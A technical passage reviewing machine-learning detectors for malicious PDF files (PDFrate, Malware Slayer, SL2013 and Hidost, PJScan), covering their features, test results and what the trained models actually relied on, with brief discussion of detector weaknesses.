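Each feature has a 43 in 202 chance (about 21%) of being a candidate at any one branching point. The forest therefore cannot rely on only a few strong features. For example, `count_font` is unavailable at roughly four out of five branching points, so the tree has to use another feature there.

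In Smutz and Stavrou's tests, the forest had an error of 0.19% on the training collection, against 17% for a support vector machine and 27% for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats all features as independent. But they ran all three with default settings, so the comparison shows little about how well a tuned support vector machine could do. In their 2019 survey, Maiorca and colleagues attribute the general success of tree ensembles on PDFs to their ability to handle mixed kinds of data, especially counts.

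Files that the forest labels malicious go to a second forest, which separates targeted from opportunistic attacks. A targeted attack is aimed at a particular victim, often for espionage, while an opportunistic one goes to anybody. Smutz and Stavrou assigned these labels using evidence such as victim-specific deception and links to other known targeted attacks. They preferred two forests to a single forest with three classes because each is easier to tune and assess separately.

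### Tests on Contagio files and university traffic

The training set had 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files from Contagio. Of the malicious files, 4,802 were opportunistic and 198 were targeted. A file counted as malicious only if it exploited a software flaw to run code, so a PDF with a link to a malicious website counted as benign.

In tenfold cross-validation, with a threshold of half the votes, PDFrate caught 4,990 malicious files (99.8%) and wrongly flagged four benign ones (0.08%). At a threshold of 60%, it caught 4,981 and had no false positives. These results probably overstate PDFrate's accuracy, because many of the malicious files were near-copies of one another. Smutz and Stavrou grouped them by the combination of names that five virus scanners gave them, and the 4,802 opportunistic files formed only 812 variants. That is about six files per variant, so most malicious test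 files would have had a near-copy in the training data.

The university traffic, which Smutz and Stavrou call the operational set, was a harder test. Most of its 100,000 files came from about six days of web and email traffic, and all of them were separate from the training set, which was months older. The 297 malicious files were 286 opportunistic attacks and 11 targeted ones. The targeted attacks came from 18 months of monitoring, because a single week had too few. PDFrate, trained on the Contagio files, had these results:

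| Share of votes required | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 297 (100%) | 243 (0.24%) | 55% |
| 60% | 283 (95.3%) | 132 (0.13%) | 68% |
| 70% | 281 (94.6%) | 57 (0.06%) | 83% |
| 80% | 277 (93.3%) | 21 (0.02%) | 93% |

At the 50% threshold, the false positive rate was three times as high as in cross-validation. This produced about 40 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms were false. An operator could reduce false alarms by more than 90% by requiring 80% of the votes, but would then miss 20 attacks. The training results would have been a poor guide to choosing the threshold. They suggested there would be no false positives at 60%, but the real traffic produced 132.

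The perfect detection rate at the 50% threshold is also less robust than it looks. Raising the threshold to 60% misses 14 malicious files, while raising it further to 80% misses only six more. The 14 files were probably near-copies, since the 286 opportunistic attacks belonged to just 31 variants. In the technical report, with 135 features and almost the same files, all 295 malicious files received at least 65% of the votes, with 89 false alarms. The difference may only reflect how one small family of files happened to score, so it doesn't show that the extra features did harm.

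The variants are better evidence for PDFrate. The operational set had 40 of them, counting the targeted ones, and only seven also occurred in the training set. PDFrate caught the other 33 as well, although a scanner had needed new signature names for them. This is good evidence that the features carry over to new attacks, at least for some months, but it rests on a few dozen independent cases, not 297.

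The test is also limited by its labels. Smutz and Stavrou used the five scanners to find the malicious files and checked by hand those that only one scanner had flagged. An attack that every scanner missed would have been labeled benign, so the test would have counted it as a false alarm if PDFrate caught it and as a correct verdict if PDFrate missed it.

The second forest also did well, although the data were very limited. In cross-validation at the 50% threshold, it correctly identified 188 of the 198 targeted attacks and misclassified 13 of the 4,802 opportunistic ones as targeted. On the operational set, it identified all 11 targeted attacks and misclassified three of the 286 others as targeted. Raising the threshold to 70% eliminated those three errors, but the forest then identified only nine of the 11 targeted attacks.

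Extracting features from the 10,000 training files took 14 minutes on one processor core, or 84 milliseconds per file. This was slow for a plain text search because the program went through each file once for every pattern. Smutz and Stavrou estimated that matching all the patterns in a single pass would be about ten times faster. Classifying the 10,000 vectors took one second.

Smutz and Stavrou also simulated attackers who imitate benign feature values, a test that depends on which features an attacker can really change.

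### Malware Slayer: keywords chosen from data

*A Pattern Recognition System for Malicious PDF Files Detection* (Maiorca, Giacinto and Corona, 2012) presented a detector, later known as Malware Slayer, that took keyword counting further and used almost no other features. It runs PDFiD, a small program that searches a PDF for names such as `/JavaScript` and `/Font`. The feature vector records how often each selected name occurs, and a random forest classifies it.

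Slayer differs from PDFrate mainly in how its features are chosen. Smutz and Stavrou chose PDFrate's features using their knowledge of the format and of past attacks. Slayer takes its keywords from the training files, keeping those that appear in enough of them, as Maiorca and colleagues explain in the 2019 survey. This can include keywords that no expert would have thought to count, and a new training set automatically gives a new list. But the feature vector leaves out any keyword that is rare in the training files, even if a new attack depends on it.

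Slayer's vector is also narrower, with no metadata lengths, positions or image sizes, so it cannot reflect an odd producer entry or a document identifier with two values. According to the survey, PDFiD does not analyse embedded code or files either. For the example file, Slayer would count names such as `/Page`, `/JS` and `/OpenAction` if they were on its list, and would ignore the sizes of the two pages.

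Maiorca and his co-authors report in their abstract that Slayer was more effective than other research tools and most commercial antivirus products. A 2015 successor, Slayer NEO, kept the keyword counts, replaced PDFiD with two fuller parsers, and added a few features for JavaScript functions with known flaws. These changes suggest its designers no longer considered counts from the raw file sufficient.

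### Counts and metadata in current detectors

Researchers still build PDF detectors from features like these. Sharmila and Tiwari (2026) describe a vector of 170 features in *PDFInspect*, many of which closely match PDFrate's. For each metadata entry, they count the characters, digits, capitals, dots and other symbols. They sort images into the same five size classes as PDFrate, add up the pixels, divide the total by the file size and record the positions of the images. Some feature names, such as `count_image_xsmall` and `ratio_imagepx_size`, are also identical. Unlike PDFrate, they read the files with parsing libraries, and they add measures of randomness in the text and of how words on a page connect to one another.

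They tested the features on 262,113 files, about half of them malicious. A random forest reached 96.1% accuracy with counts of objects, pages and suspicious keywords alone, and 97.5% with all the features. The gain was larger for their best model, a new type of neural network, which went from 96.4% to 99.3%.

These figures, which look weaker than PDFrate's, can't be compared with them directly because the collections are too different. They also come from a balanced set of files. If the best model's 0.7% error rate were the same for both classes, it would raise about 700 false alarms on the university traffic, where PDFrate raised 243.

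Uddaula, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Ensemble Machine Learning Framework for Malicious PDF Detection*, use a much shorter list of 19 features. Most are counts or flags for markers that PDFrate also searches for, such as `obj`, `endobj`, `stream`, `/JS` and `/OpenAction`. They also describe a feature for the JBIG2 image filter, which Smutz and Stavrou had deliberately left out. Their data came from CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022, a public collection whose makers tried to select malicious and benign files that are hard to tell apart.

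Their random forest had an accuracy of 99.48%, compared with 98.76% for a neural network, or about ten errors against 24 on a test set of roughly 1,940 files. The two JavaScript keywords influenced the verdicts most. The result shows that a few counts can be enough to separate the classes in a fixed collection. But the training and test files came from the same collection, so the result is weaker evidence about new attacks than PDFrate's test on university traffic.

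PDFrate's features also remain in use through Mimicus, an open-source program that Šrndić and Laskov wrote to test attacks on PDFrate. It includes their version of the 135 published features and ready-made training vectors, so researchers can work with this type of detector without collecting malware. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Dayton, describes Mimicus as widely adopted. The thesis proposes replacing Mimicus's keyword features with statistics of the bytes in raw and decoded streams, on the grounds that an attacker can alter a document's structure, and with it the keyword features, without changing what the document does.

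## SL2013 and Hidost: paths through the object tree

In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov avoided the errors of PDFrate's raw-file search by going back to a parser. Their detector, SL2013, parses PDFs with Poppler, the library PJScan also used, and follows references from the Catalog as a viewer would. It records how the objects connect and ignores nearly everything else, including the text of scripts.

SL2013 and Hidost analyze document structure instead of scripts, which are hard to find and easy to disguise. Their designers expected malicious content to affect a document's structure in ways that would be easier to measure. Maiorca and Biggio point out that this kind of detector can catch attacks in any language, including the Flash attacks that PJScan was not built for. They add that a malicious file made of the same objects as a legitimate document could probably mislead it.

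Šrndić and Laskov thought the PDF format too complex for hand-picked features like PDFrate's, so they took theirs from the files themselves.

### Structural paths

In a PDF's object tree, every dictionary entry is a branch labelled with its key, and every array element is a branch without a label. The leaves are simple values such as numbers, strings and names. Empty arrays and empty dictionaries also count as leaves. A structural path is the sequence of keys that leads from the Catalog to a leaf. In the example file, the path `/Pages/Count` leads to the number 2.

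Several leaves can share a path because array branches have no labels. The example's `/Kids` array holds two pages, and each page has a `/MediaBox` array of four numbers, so `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox` leads to eight leaves. These are all the paths in the file:

| Structural path | Values at its end | Count |
|---|---|---|
| `/OpenAction/JS` | `alert('Hello!');` | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/S` | `/JavaScript` | 1 |
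| `/Pages/Count` | 2 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox` | 0, 0, 612, 792, 0, 0, 333, 444 | 8 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Parent` | `3 0 R`, `3 0 R` | 2 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Resources` | not shown in the example | |
| `/Pages/Kids/Type` | `/Page`, `/Page` | 2 |
| `/Pages/Type` | `/Pages` | 1 |
| `/Type` | `/Catalog` | 1 |

SL2013 keeps the paths and discards the values, a representation called a bag-of-paths. The bag for the example shows that the document has an open action with a script but not what the script contains, so it would stay the same if an exploit replaced the greeting.

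### From a graph with loops to a finite list

Both pages in the example refer back to object 3 under `/Parent`. A program that followed every reference would loop forever, going from `/Pages` to `/Pages/Kids/Parent`, which is the same object, then to `/Pages/Kids/Parent/Kids/Parent`. SL2013 avoids this by following a reference only if it leads to an object it has not yet visited. It cannot ignore references altogether, because it would then hardly get beyond the Catalog.

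It uses a breadth-first search, which finishes one level of the tree before starting the next. For the example file, the search goes as follows:

1. It reads the Catalog's entries in alphabetical order: `/OpenAction`, `/Pages` and `/Type`. The last of these is a leaf.
2. It reads the entries one level down. `/OpenAction` has the leaves `/JS` and `/S`. `/Pages` leads to object 3, which has the leaves `/Count` and `/Type` and the array `/Kids`.
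3. It follows `/Kids` to the two pages and reads their entries. `/Parent` points to object 3, which the search has already visited, so it treats the reference as a leaf and goes no further.

The search always reaches an object by a shortest path first, and SL2013 keeps that path. Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the shortest path is the most meaningful one. For example, `/Pages` describes object 3 better than `/Pages/Kids/Parent` does. Their only evidence was that, in their experience, the resulting paths made sense. The alphabetical order matters because the PDF standard doesn't prescribe an order for dictionary entries, so without it two files with the same structure could produce different lists.

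The shortest-path rule can also give the same kind of object different paths in different documents. For example, an open action can send the viewer to a certain page instead of running a script, and it then contains a reference to that page. The search reaches the page through `/OpenAction` before it does through `/Pages/Kids`, so it lists the page's contents under the action. This is probably why Šrndić found paths like `/OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet` in real files, although `/Resources` normally belongs to a page.

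A detector could avoid this problem by keeping the whole graph. Šrndić and Laskov decided against this because graphs are computationally hard to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the graph in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. They encode each object's content with a language model and classify the resulting graph of references with a neural network.

### Binary, count and frequency features

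Šrndić and Laskov tried binary, count and frequency features to turn a bag-of-paths into numbers. Frequency features divide a path's count by the total count for all paths in the file.

The counts for the example file add up to 17 without `/Resources`. The three values for `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox` are therefore 1, 8 and 8/17 (about 0.47). For `/OpenAction/JS` they are 1, 1 and 1/17 (about 0.06).

Frequency features have a clear disadvantage here. Each page in the example adds six leaves, so a 100-page version would have 605. The script would be just as dangerous, but the frequency of `/OpenAction/JS` would fall from 0.06 to less than 0.002, while its binary value would still be 1.

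Binary features detected malicious files slightly better than the other two, so SL2013 uses them. It therefore cannot distinguish one script under a given path from fifty, but an attacker gains nothing by repeating a benign path that the file already contains.

### The 1,000-file rule

Šrndić and Laskov found over nine million different paths in their files. Two thirds of the paths each appeared in only one file, largely because the PDF format lets software make up names in many dictionaries. One program may call a font `F1` and another `F42`, and each name creates new paths.

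To keep the computation manageable, SL2013 uses only paths that occur in at least 1,000 files. This leaves 6,087 features, fewer than one in a thousand of the original paths. The selection ignores whether the files are malicious or benign. Šrndić and Laskov chose not to pick the paths that best separate the two classes because they thought this would tie the features too closely to one collection. It would also have made evasion easier, because attackers could add the paths typical of benign files.

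Later papers often call SL2013 Hidost. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) uses that name for the version with 6,087 binary features, which it describes as the shortest paths to all objects, including those in the middle of the tree. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) distinguishes the two detectors, giving 6,087 features for SL2013 and 961 for the version of Hidost used there. The feature count is often the easiest way to tell which detector a paper tested.

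The 1,000-file rule leaves rare paths out of the feature vector, so nothing stored at them can affect the score. Rare paths are of little use on average for separating the classes, but a single one is enough to hold an attack. For example, SL2013 has no feature for malicious content placed under a font with a long random name. Šrndić later described this kind of hiding as easy to carry out and as the detector's primary security weakness. SL2013 may still detect the rest of the attack, because an ordinary open action that starts a script has its own features.

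As with Malware Slayer's keyword list, the gap also affects attacks that nobody has tried to hide, because a new exploit's paths are not added to the list until they appear in 1,000 files. Liu and colleagues also warn that keeping only some of the paths may lose part of their meaning.

### Laboratory tests

Šrndić and Laskov collected about 659,000 PDFs, most of them from VirusTotal. They also ran 1,000 Google searches with only a date range as the search term, which gave them 90,834 ordinary documents without VirusTotal's bias towards suspicious files.

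They trained both a decision tree and a support vector machine. The support vector machine used a radial basis function kernel, which measures the similarity of two files *x* and *x*′ as

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*′‖²)

With binary features, ‖*x* − *x*′‖² is the number of selected paths that occur in only one of the two files. Two files with the same paths have a similarity of 1. Šrndić and Laskov set γ to 0.0025, so two files that differ in 100 paths have a similarity of about 0.78.

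The first two rows of this table give the results of fivefold cross-validation. The third row gives the results of applying the models from the first row to malicious files that VirusTotal received about two months later.

| Test | Tree: malicious files caught | Tree: false positives | SVM: malicious files caught | SVM: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,207 malicious files, 90,834 benign files from Google | 99.73% | 51 (0.056%) | 99.88% | 10 (0.011%) |
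| Same malicious files, 79,200 benign files from VirusTotal | 99.77% | 68 (0.086%) | 99.88% | 27 (0.034%) |
| 11,409 newer malicious files | 93.6% | not tested | 95.3% | not tested |

The introduction to the 2013 paper gives the support vector machine's false positive rates as 0.0001% and 0.0003%. The paper's tables show rates about a hundred times higher, though still very low, so the figures in the introduction are evidently fractions with a percent sign added by mistake.

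Both versions of SL2013 caught more of the malicious files than any of the 43 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, 30 of which missed at least 15%. The comparison is limited, though, because VirusTotal ran only the command-line versions of the engines, which examine files without opening them. The engines also supplied the labels, so the test contained no attacks that all of them had missed, and no engine could have a false positive.

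The support vector machine missed 0.12% of the malicious files in cross-validation but 4.7% of the newer ones. Šrndić and Laskov did not repeat the test on newer benign files because they had seen no significant change in benign files.

A detection rate of 95% after two months without retraining is still good. Šrndić's explanation is that attackers at the time had to keep changing their files to escape antivirus signatures, but could do so without changing the document structure. They also had no reason to adapt to SL2013, because nobody had deployed it commercially. The result therefore shows how quickly malicious PDFs changed when attackers weren't trying to evade this detector, and a widely used version might have become outdated sooner.

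### Ten weeks of weekly retraining

The most realistic test used 32,526 malicious and 407,037 benign files that VirusTotal received over 14 weeks, from July to October 2012. Every week from the fifth on, Šrndić and Laskov selected features and trained a new support vector machine on the files from the previous four weeks, then applied it to the current week's files. They left out the decision tree because it took too long to train.

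SL2013 caught 87.14% of the malicious files over the ten weeks, while the best antivirus engine caught 92.81%. Its false positive rate was 0.0655%, about six times the laboratory rate for the Google files and twice the rate for the VirusTotal files, although the 2013 paper describes it as the same as in the laboratory. At that rate, SL2013 would produce about 65 false alarms on as many benign files as in Smutz and Stavrou's university traffic, compared with PDFrate's 243, but the two tests used very different files.

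The detection rate varied widely from week to week. SL2013 did better than the best engine in seven of the ten weeks, equally well in week 8, and worse in weeks 12 and 14.

In week 14, more than 900 of the files flagged as malicious would not open in Poppler. PDFrate would at least have scored them all. Šrndić and Laskov did not investigate the failures further and suggested that the files were either too damaged to harm anyone or had exposed faults in Poppler, in which case a better parser would solve the problem. But a viewer may open a file that Poppler cannot, so the failures could include working attacks. Liu and colleagues consider this dependence on a parser one of Hidost's main weaknesses, because exploits often come in malformed files.

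### The week 12 failure

The number of malicious files rose from about 2,000 to about 5,000 in week 12, the first week of October. Most of them belonged to two groups, of 1,842 and 2,595 files. Every file differed from the others in its bytes, but all the files in a group had the same bag-of-paths. The smaller group had 99 paths, and the larger group had those 99 plus 11 more. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that most of these files came from a single source, probably a program that generated variants automatically.

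SL2013 missed all 1,842 files in the smaller group because they shared one feature vector, which was just on the benign side of the boundary. As a result, SL2013 missed 37% of the week's malicious files.

The two groups were very similar, but the larger one was clearly on the malicious side. If all 11 extra paths were among the selected features, the kernel similarity between the groups was exp(−0.0275), or about 0.97. To find out why the verdicts differed, Šrndić and Laskov trained a linear support vector machine, which made the same mistake but has weights that a person can read. Eight of the 11 extra paths were strong signs of a malicious file.

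Unlike signatures, SL2013 gives the same verdict to every variant with the same structure, whether that verdict is right or wrong. It classified the larger group correctly and the smaller group incorrectly, so the 4,437 files in the two groups amounted to only two test cases.

The ten test weeks contained fewer malicious files than the 32,526 in the full collection, so the smaller group lowered the overall detection rate by at least 5.7 percentage points. Without that one error, SL2013 would have done about as well as the best antivirus engine, or better. Although the 87.14% detection rate fairly reflects what a user would have experienced, it is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack SL2013 could recognise.

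Weekly retraining added examples from week 12 to the training set, so SL2013 correctly classified the files with the same structure that arrived in the following weeks. Retraining would not have protected an organisation that received the files when they first appeared.

### Hidost: merging equivalent paths

Hidost, the 2016 successor to SL2013, also works on Flash files, which have a similar tree structure. For PDFs, it differs from SL2013 mainly in that it merges equivalent paths, keeps some of the values at their ends, and uses a random forest of 200 trees in the experiments.

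Merging, which Šrndić calls structural path consolidation, addresses the made-up names and repeated keys that create so many different paths. Hidost has 19 rules for PDFs. Each rule searches for a pattern in a path and replaces part of it. Two of them work like this:

| Purpose of the rule | Original paths | Merged path |
|---|---|---|
| Replace made-up resource names with `Name` | `/Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F1` and `/Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F42` | `/Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/Name` |
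| Remove repeated levels of the page tree | `/Pages/Kids/Resources` and `/Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources` | `/Pages/Resources` |

The page-tree rule is necessary because PDF software can nest groups of pages inside larger groups. Each level adds another `/Kids` to the path, but a page's resources serve the same purpose at any depth. When both rules apply, the two font paths become `/Pages/Resources/Font/Name`. Other rules do the same for linked lists, form resources and the names of embedded files.

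Šrndić wrote the rules by looking through the paths in his collection for groups that differed only in a name or a repeated key. He tried to cover general parts of the PDF format rather than peculiarities of the collection, but did not try to make the list complete.

### Numbers at the ends of paths

SL2013 discards all the values in a document. Hidost keeps numbers and true-or-false values and replaces everything else, such as strings and names, with 1. The example's script therefore becomes 1, as it would in SL2013, while the value for `/Pages/Count` is 2.

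If a path leads to several values, Hidost uses their median, which extreme values affect less than they affect the mean. In order, the eight `/MediaBox` values in the example are 0, 0, 0, 0, 333, 444, 612 and 792. The median is halfway between the fourth and fifth:

(0 + 333) / 2 = 166.5

This number can help a learning algorithm, even though it is not the width or height of either page, because documents with the same page sizes get the same value. A document with only US letter pages, for example, always gets 306.

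Hidost gives the value 0 to paths that don't occur in a file. A path that is present can also have a median of 0, so the value is ambiguous in a way that SL2013's features are not. For example, if every page in a document has the entry `/Rotate 0`, Hidost gives the path the same value as if the entry were missing.

The numeric values made no significant difference for PDFs, but they reduced false positives by up to half for Flash files. Šrndić suggests that malicious PDFs tend to contain structures that are rare in benign ones, so the presence of a path is already informative. Malicious Flash files more often have ordinary structures with unusual values.

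### What the revision changed

Hidost went through the same ten-week test as SL2013. It caught more malicious PDFs than any antivirus engine on VirusTotal, even though Šrndić collected the engines' verdicts after the test, which gave antivirus vendors time to add detections.

Most of the improvement over SL2013 came from the random forest. When Šrndić used the forest with SL2013's original features, the detection rate for week 12 rose considerably, and the results were almost the same as Hidost's. The 1,842 files still shared a single vector, but the forest could classify it better, so describing files by their paths did not make the week 12 failure unavoidable.

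The detectors also differ much less when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It was above 0.99 for every version in every week, including week 12 for SL2013 with its original support vector machine. The 1,842 missed files were close to the boundary and still scored higher than nearly all benign files. A slightly lower threshold would have caught them, but nobody could have known that in advance.

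Merging paths had no effect on detection either, but it made the feature set much smaller. With the 1,000-file rule applied to each four-week training set, the average number of features fell from 10,412.5 to 1,237.4, or by 88%. (The higher number is hard to reconcile with SL2013's 6,087. Any path that occurs in 1,000 files of one training set also occurs in 1,000 files of the whole collection. The 6,087 paths probably came from the laboratory files alone.)

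Merging also made the features more stable. Software makers keep introducing new names, so the list of common paths changes from week to week. Almost a fifth of the features disappeared in one week of the test without merging, while well over 90% stayed the same every week with it, and the overall rate of change fell by about half. This makes models from different weeks easier to compare, and a month-old model is less likely to depend on names no longer in use.

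The effect on hidden content is harder to judge, because the ten-week test did not include attackers trying to exploit the gap. Šrndić's claim that merging closes this way of evading detection is too strong, as his own discussion of its limits shows. The rules cover only places where he knew that names vary, and Hidost cannot recognise when a path makes no sense in a PDF. He names the Catalog as a remaining gap, because no rule will match an entry added there under an arbitrary name. Closing the gap would require a complete and current model of every path the format allows, which he considered beyond the scope of the work.

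The 1,000-file rule still applies after merging. A made-up font name no longer hides the font, but an unusual entry further down the same path gets a feature only if the merged path is common enough. The threshold was about 1% of each training set, and malicious files made up about 7% of the collection. A path found only in malicious files therefore had to appear in roughly one in seven of them before Hidost could use it.

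## What the trained models relied on

PDFrate, SL2013 and PJScan could each use hundreds or thousands of properties of a file, and training determined how much each property counted. Some of these properties are part of the attack, while others are incidental features, which the attack does not need. A feature is conserved, rather than incidental, if removing it from a malicious file would break the file's malicious function.

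According to Smutz and Stavrou, documents of the same class resemble each other for reasons "varying among necessity, convenience, convention, and ambivalence". They don't define the four words but give an example from each end of the range. Features that reflect JavaScript may be hard for an attacker to change, because a script is often the most practical way to trigger an exploit, whereas the name of the program that produced the file is trivial to fake or delete.

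Convention and ambivalence are hard to tell apart in a finished file, since both come down to the attacker's tools and habits. Their list also leaves out the way researchers collect the files, which can create differences that have nothing to do with attackers. This gives four reasons why a property may mark malicious files:

| Reason | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The attack fails without the property | A script, if the fault is in one of the viewer's JavaScript functions |
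| Convenience | The attacker could do without it, at some cost | A script that prepares memory for a fault elsewhere in the viewer |
| Tools and habits | The attacker's software leaves it there and the attacker doesn't care | A missing title |
| Collection | Researchers gathered the two classes differently | Benign files that are years older than the malicious ones |

Only necessity makes a feature conserved. Convenience, tools and collection all produce incidental features, although a convenient one can be expensive to give up.

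### Fonts, scripts and metadata in PDFrate

Smutz and Stavrou ranked PDFrate's features by mean decrease in accuracy, a standard measure for random forests. The procedure shuffles one feature's values among the files that a tree was not trained on and measures how much worse the tree then classifies them. The feature's importance is the average drop in accuracy over all the trees.

Six features mattered somewhat more than the rest: `count_font`, `count_javascript`, `count_js`, `count_stream_diff`, `pos_box_max` and `image_totalpx`, the total number of pixels in the document's images. Only the two JavaScript counts are obviously connected to an attack. The others describe fonts, stream markers, page layout and images.

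Nine of the top 25 features describe metadata or document identifiers. They include the time zones of the creation and modification dates, which don't affect whether an exploit works. The time zones may reflect where the attackers' software ran or its default settings. They may instead reflect where the benign documents in the Contagio collection came from, in which case they are unrelated to the attackers.

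The ranking does not show whether a high value indicates a malicious or a benign file. In a later experiment, Šrndić used an algorithm to move a malicious file's PDFrate values towards those of benign files. The changes included more fonts, pages and images, an author's name, and fewer JavaScript markers. A typical malicious file therefore contained a script and little other content.

A feature can also rank high without the forest depending on it. Smutz and Stavrou removed the top six features one at a time, retraining after each removal. The error rose from 0.14% to 0.21% without `count_font`, to 0.28% when they also removed `count_javascript`, and to 0.29% without all six. On 10,000 training files, that is an increase from about 14 errors to 29. The other 196 features evidently contained almost the same information, probably because a document with few fonts also tends to have few objects,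 no pictures and little metadata.

This overlap makes much of the ranking unstable. Šrndić trained his own version of PDFrate on the same files with the 135 published features. Fonts and the two JavaScript counts were again the top three, but `count_stream_diff` and `image_totalpx` dropped out of the top ten, which now included the positions of the end-of-file markers and the length of the shortest stream.

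### Paths that marked benign and malicious files

The linear support vector machine that Šrndić and Laskov trained to explain SL2013's week 12 failure has a weight for each path. They published these examples of the paths that most strongly indicated each class:

| Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|
| `/Metadata` | `/AcroForm/XFA` |
| `/Type` | `/Names/JavaScript` |
| `/Pages/Kids` | `/Names/EmbeddedFiles` |
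| `/OpenAction/Contents` | `/Names/JavaScript/Names` |
| `/StructTreeRoot/RoleMap` | `/Pages/Kids/Type` |
| `/Pages/Kids/Contents/Length` | `/StructTreeRoot` |
| `/OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet` | `/OpenAction/Type` |
| `/OpenAction/D` | `/OpenAction/S` |
| `/Pages/Count` | `/OpenAction/JS` |
| `/PageLayout` | `/OpenAction` |

Most of the malicious paths concern scripts or the actions that start them, including the directory of named scripts (`/Names/JavaScript`) and XFA forms (`/AcroForm/XFA`).

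The benign paths are signs of an ordinary, well-formed document. Šrndić and Laskov say that malicious files tend to lack metadata, which keeps them small, and do not jump to a particular page when they open. They add that malicious files are often not well-formed and so lack entries such as `/Type` and `/Pages/Count`. These omissions are not part of an attack. A file without a page count is suspicious only because makers of malicious PDFs often left the count out and the viewer opened the file anyway.

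Several paths can reflect a single property. `/OpenAction/D`, `/OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet` and `/OpenAction/Contents` all occur in documents that open at a chosen page, so three of the ten benign examples amount to one observation. The weights also depend on one another, because a linear model's weight measures what a path adds given all the others. `/StructTreeRoot`, which leads to tags describing the document's logical structure, appears as a malicious sign, while `/StructTreeRoot/RoleMap`, one level below, appears as a benign one. Interpreting one path alone is therefore risky.

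The files missed in week 12 lacked eight paths that strongly indicated malware and that a second, very similar group of files had. The two groups probably carried the same attack, although Šrndić and Laskov did not check this. If the attack was the same, it worked just as well without those paths, so even a strong sign of malware can be incidental to the attack.

### Ordinary code in PJScan's model

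PJScan's model consists mainly of the centre of a sphere, which holds one weight for each 4-gram. These were the five highest weights in one of the models that Šrndić trained:

| 4-gram | Weight | What it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| `NAME . NAME (` | 0.0529 | A call to a function that belongs to an object |
| `NAME ASSIGN STR ;` | 0.0511 | Storing a string in a variable |
| `NAME ( NAME )` | 0.0509 | A function call |
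| `( NAME ) ;` | 0.0457 | The end of a function call |
| `; VAR NAME ASSIGN` | 0.0431 | Declaring a variable |

Almost any JavaScript program contains these patterns. The lowest-weighted 4-grams, such as `TRUE } ; IF`, are merely unusual in programming.

Šrndić compared the malicious file closest to the centre with the benign file closest to it. The malicious file had all seven of the highest-weighted 4-grams, and the benign one had five of them. His figures also reveal how many different 4-grams each file had. In a file with *k* different 4-grams, each one contributes its weight divided by √*k*. The top 4-gram contributed 0.00456 in the malicious file, so

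√*k* = 0.05285 / 0.00456 ≈ 11.6, and *k* ≈ 134

The same 4-gram contributed 0.00554 in the benign file, which gives a *k* of about 91. Both files therefore contained programs of some length, and PJScan could not distinguish the benign program from the malicious one.

A short script is classified as benign. Šrndić's example of a missed attack had only about 11 distinct 4-grams, which match those of the one-line script that ran code from the document's metadata. It contained the highest-weighted 4-gram, but most of its others were rare in malicious scripts. The benign script furthest from the centre was `print(true)`.

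Šrndić concludes that PJScan worked because JavaScript in benign PDFs was "very rudimentary from the programming point of view". This is hard to reconcile with a later chapter of his dissertation, which lists JavaScript token sequences among the features that might represent causes of malicious behaviour and not just its side effects. Token sequences do come from the attack's own code, but the ones with the highest weights indicate that a PDF contains a program, and containing a program does not make a PDF malicious.

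### Small documents with real programs

The files in PJScan's test collection explain much of what all three models learned:

| | Flagged by at least one antivirus engine | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|
| Average file size | 0.106 MB | 1.39 MB |
| Share of files with JavaScript | 59.5% | 2.4% |
| Scripts per file, among files with JavaScript | 7.2 | 241.1 |

Šrndić inspected some of the flagged files by hand and confirmed that they had no meaningful content. The benign files had far more scripts, but most were one-line commands. A flagged file usually had a few large scripts that were complete programs.

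The SL2013 collections had a similar gap in file size. Šrndić and Laskov's totals imply an average of about 37 kB for malicious files from March 2012 and about 950 kB for benign files that VirusTotal received in the same 18 days.

Much of what the models learned was that malicious files had little document content but contained real programs. PDFrate detected the lack of content from the shortage of fonts and images, and SL2013 detected it from missing paths. Both also detected the script. PJScan examined only scripts, so it could use only the difference between a program and a one-line command.

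Many malicious PDFs are sparse because a PDF delivered through a web page often serves only to exploit the viewer software. The victim may never look at it, so the attacker gains nothing by adding text or pictures. Victims of email attacks expect to read something, so those files more often contain a decoy. Smutz and Stavrou describe many malicious files as "truly Spartan", but found others with extensive ordinary content. PDFrate's training set contained more of the sparse kind because most of its malicious files came from a collection of web exploits.

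Liu and Nicholas (2023), in *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection*, show that sparseness alone can distinguish nearly all the malicious files in the Contagio collection from the benign ones. They described each file by 12 numbers about the shape of its object tree, such as its depth, number of leaves and average number of children per node, and deliberately left out keywords and JavaScript. The benign trees had about 206 nodes on average and the malicious ones about 26. Using only these 12 numbers, a random forest classified 99.75% of the files correctly in cross-validation.

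That is about as accurate as PDFrate was with 202 features on its own Contagio files. Such a result is weak evidence that a detector recognises attacks, since a detector could do nearly as well on this collection by recognising small documents.

### Differences created by the collection

The researchers' choice of files could explain some of the difference in size between the classes, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation for PJScan's corpus, because both classes came from VirusTotal on the same dates. The difference was real, at least among the files uploaded there.

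Contagio is a more doubtful dataset because its benign files were collected separately from its malicious ones, which came from a set of web exploits and a set of email attachments. If the people who assembled the benign set favoured documents from certain organisations, for example, a model could learn to treat features of those documents as signs of a harmless file. PDFrate's test on university traffic is a partial check, since both classes came from a single network. Detection stayed high there, though false positives rose, so most of what PDFrate had learned was not peculiar to Contagio.

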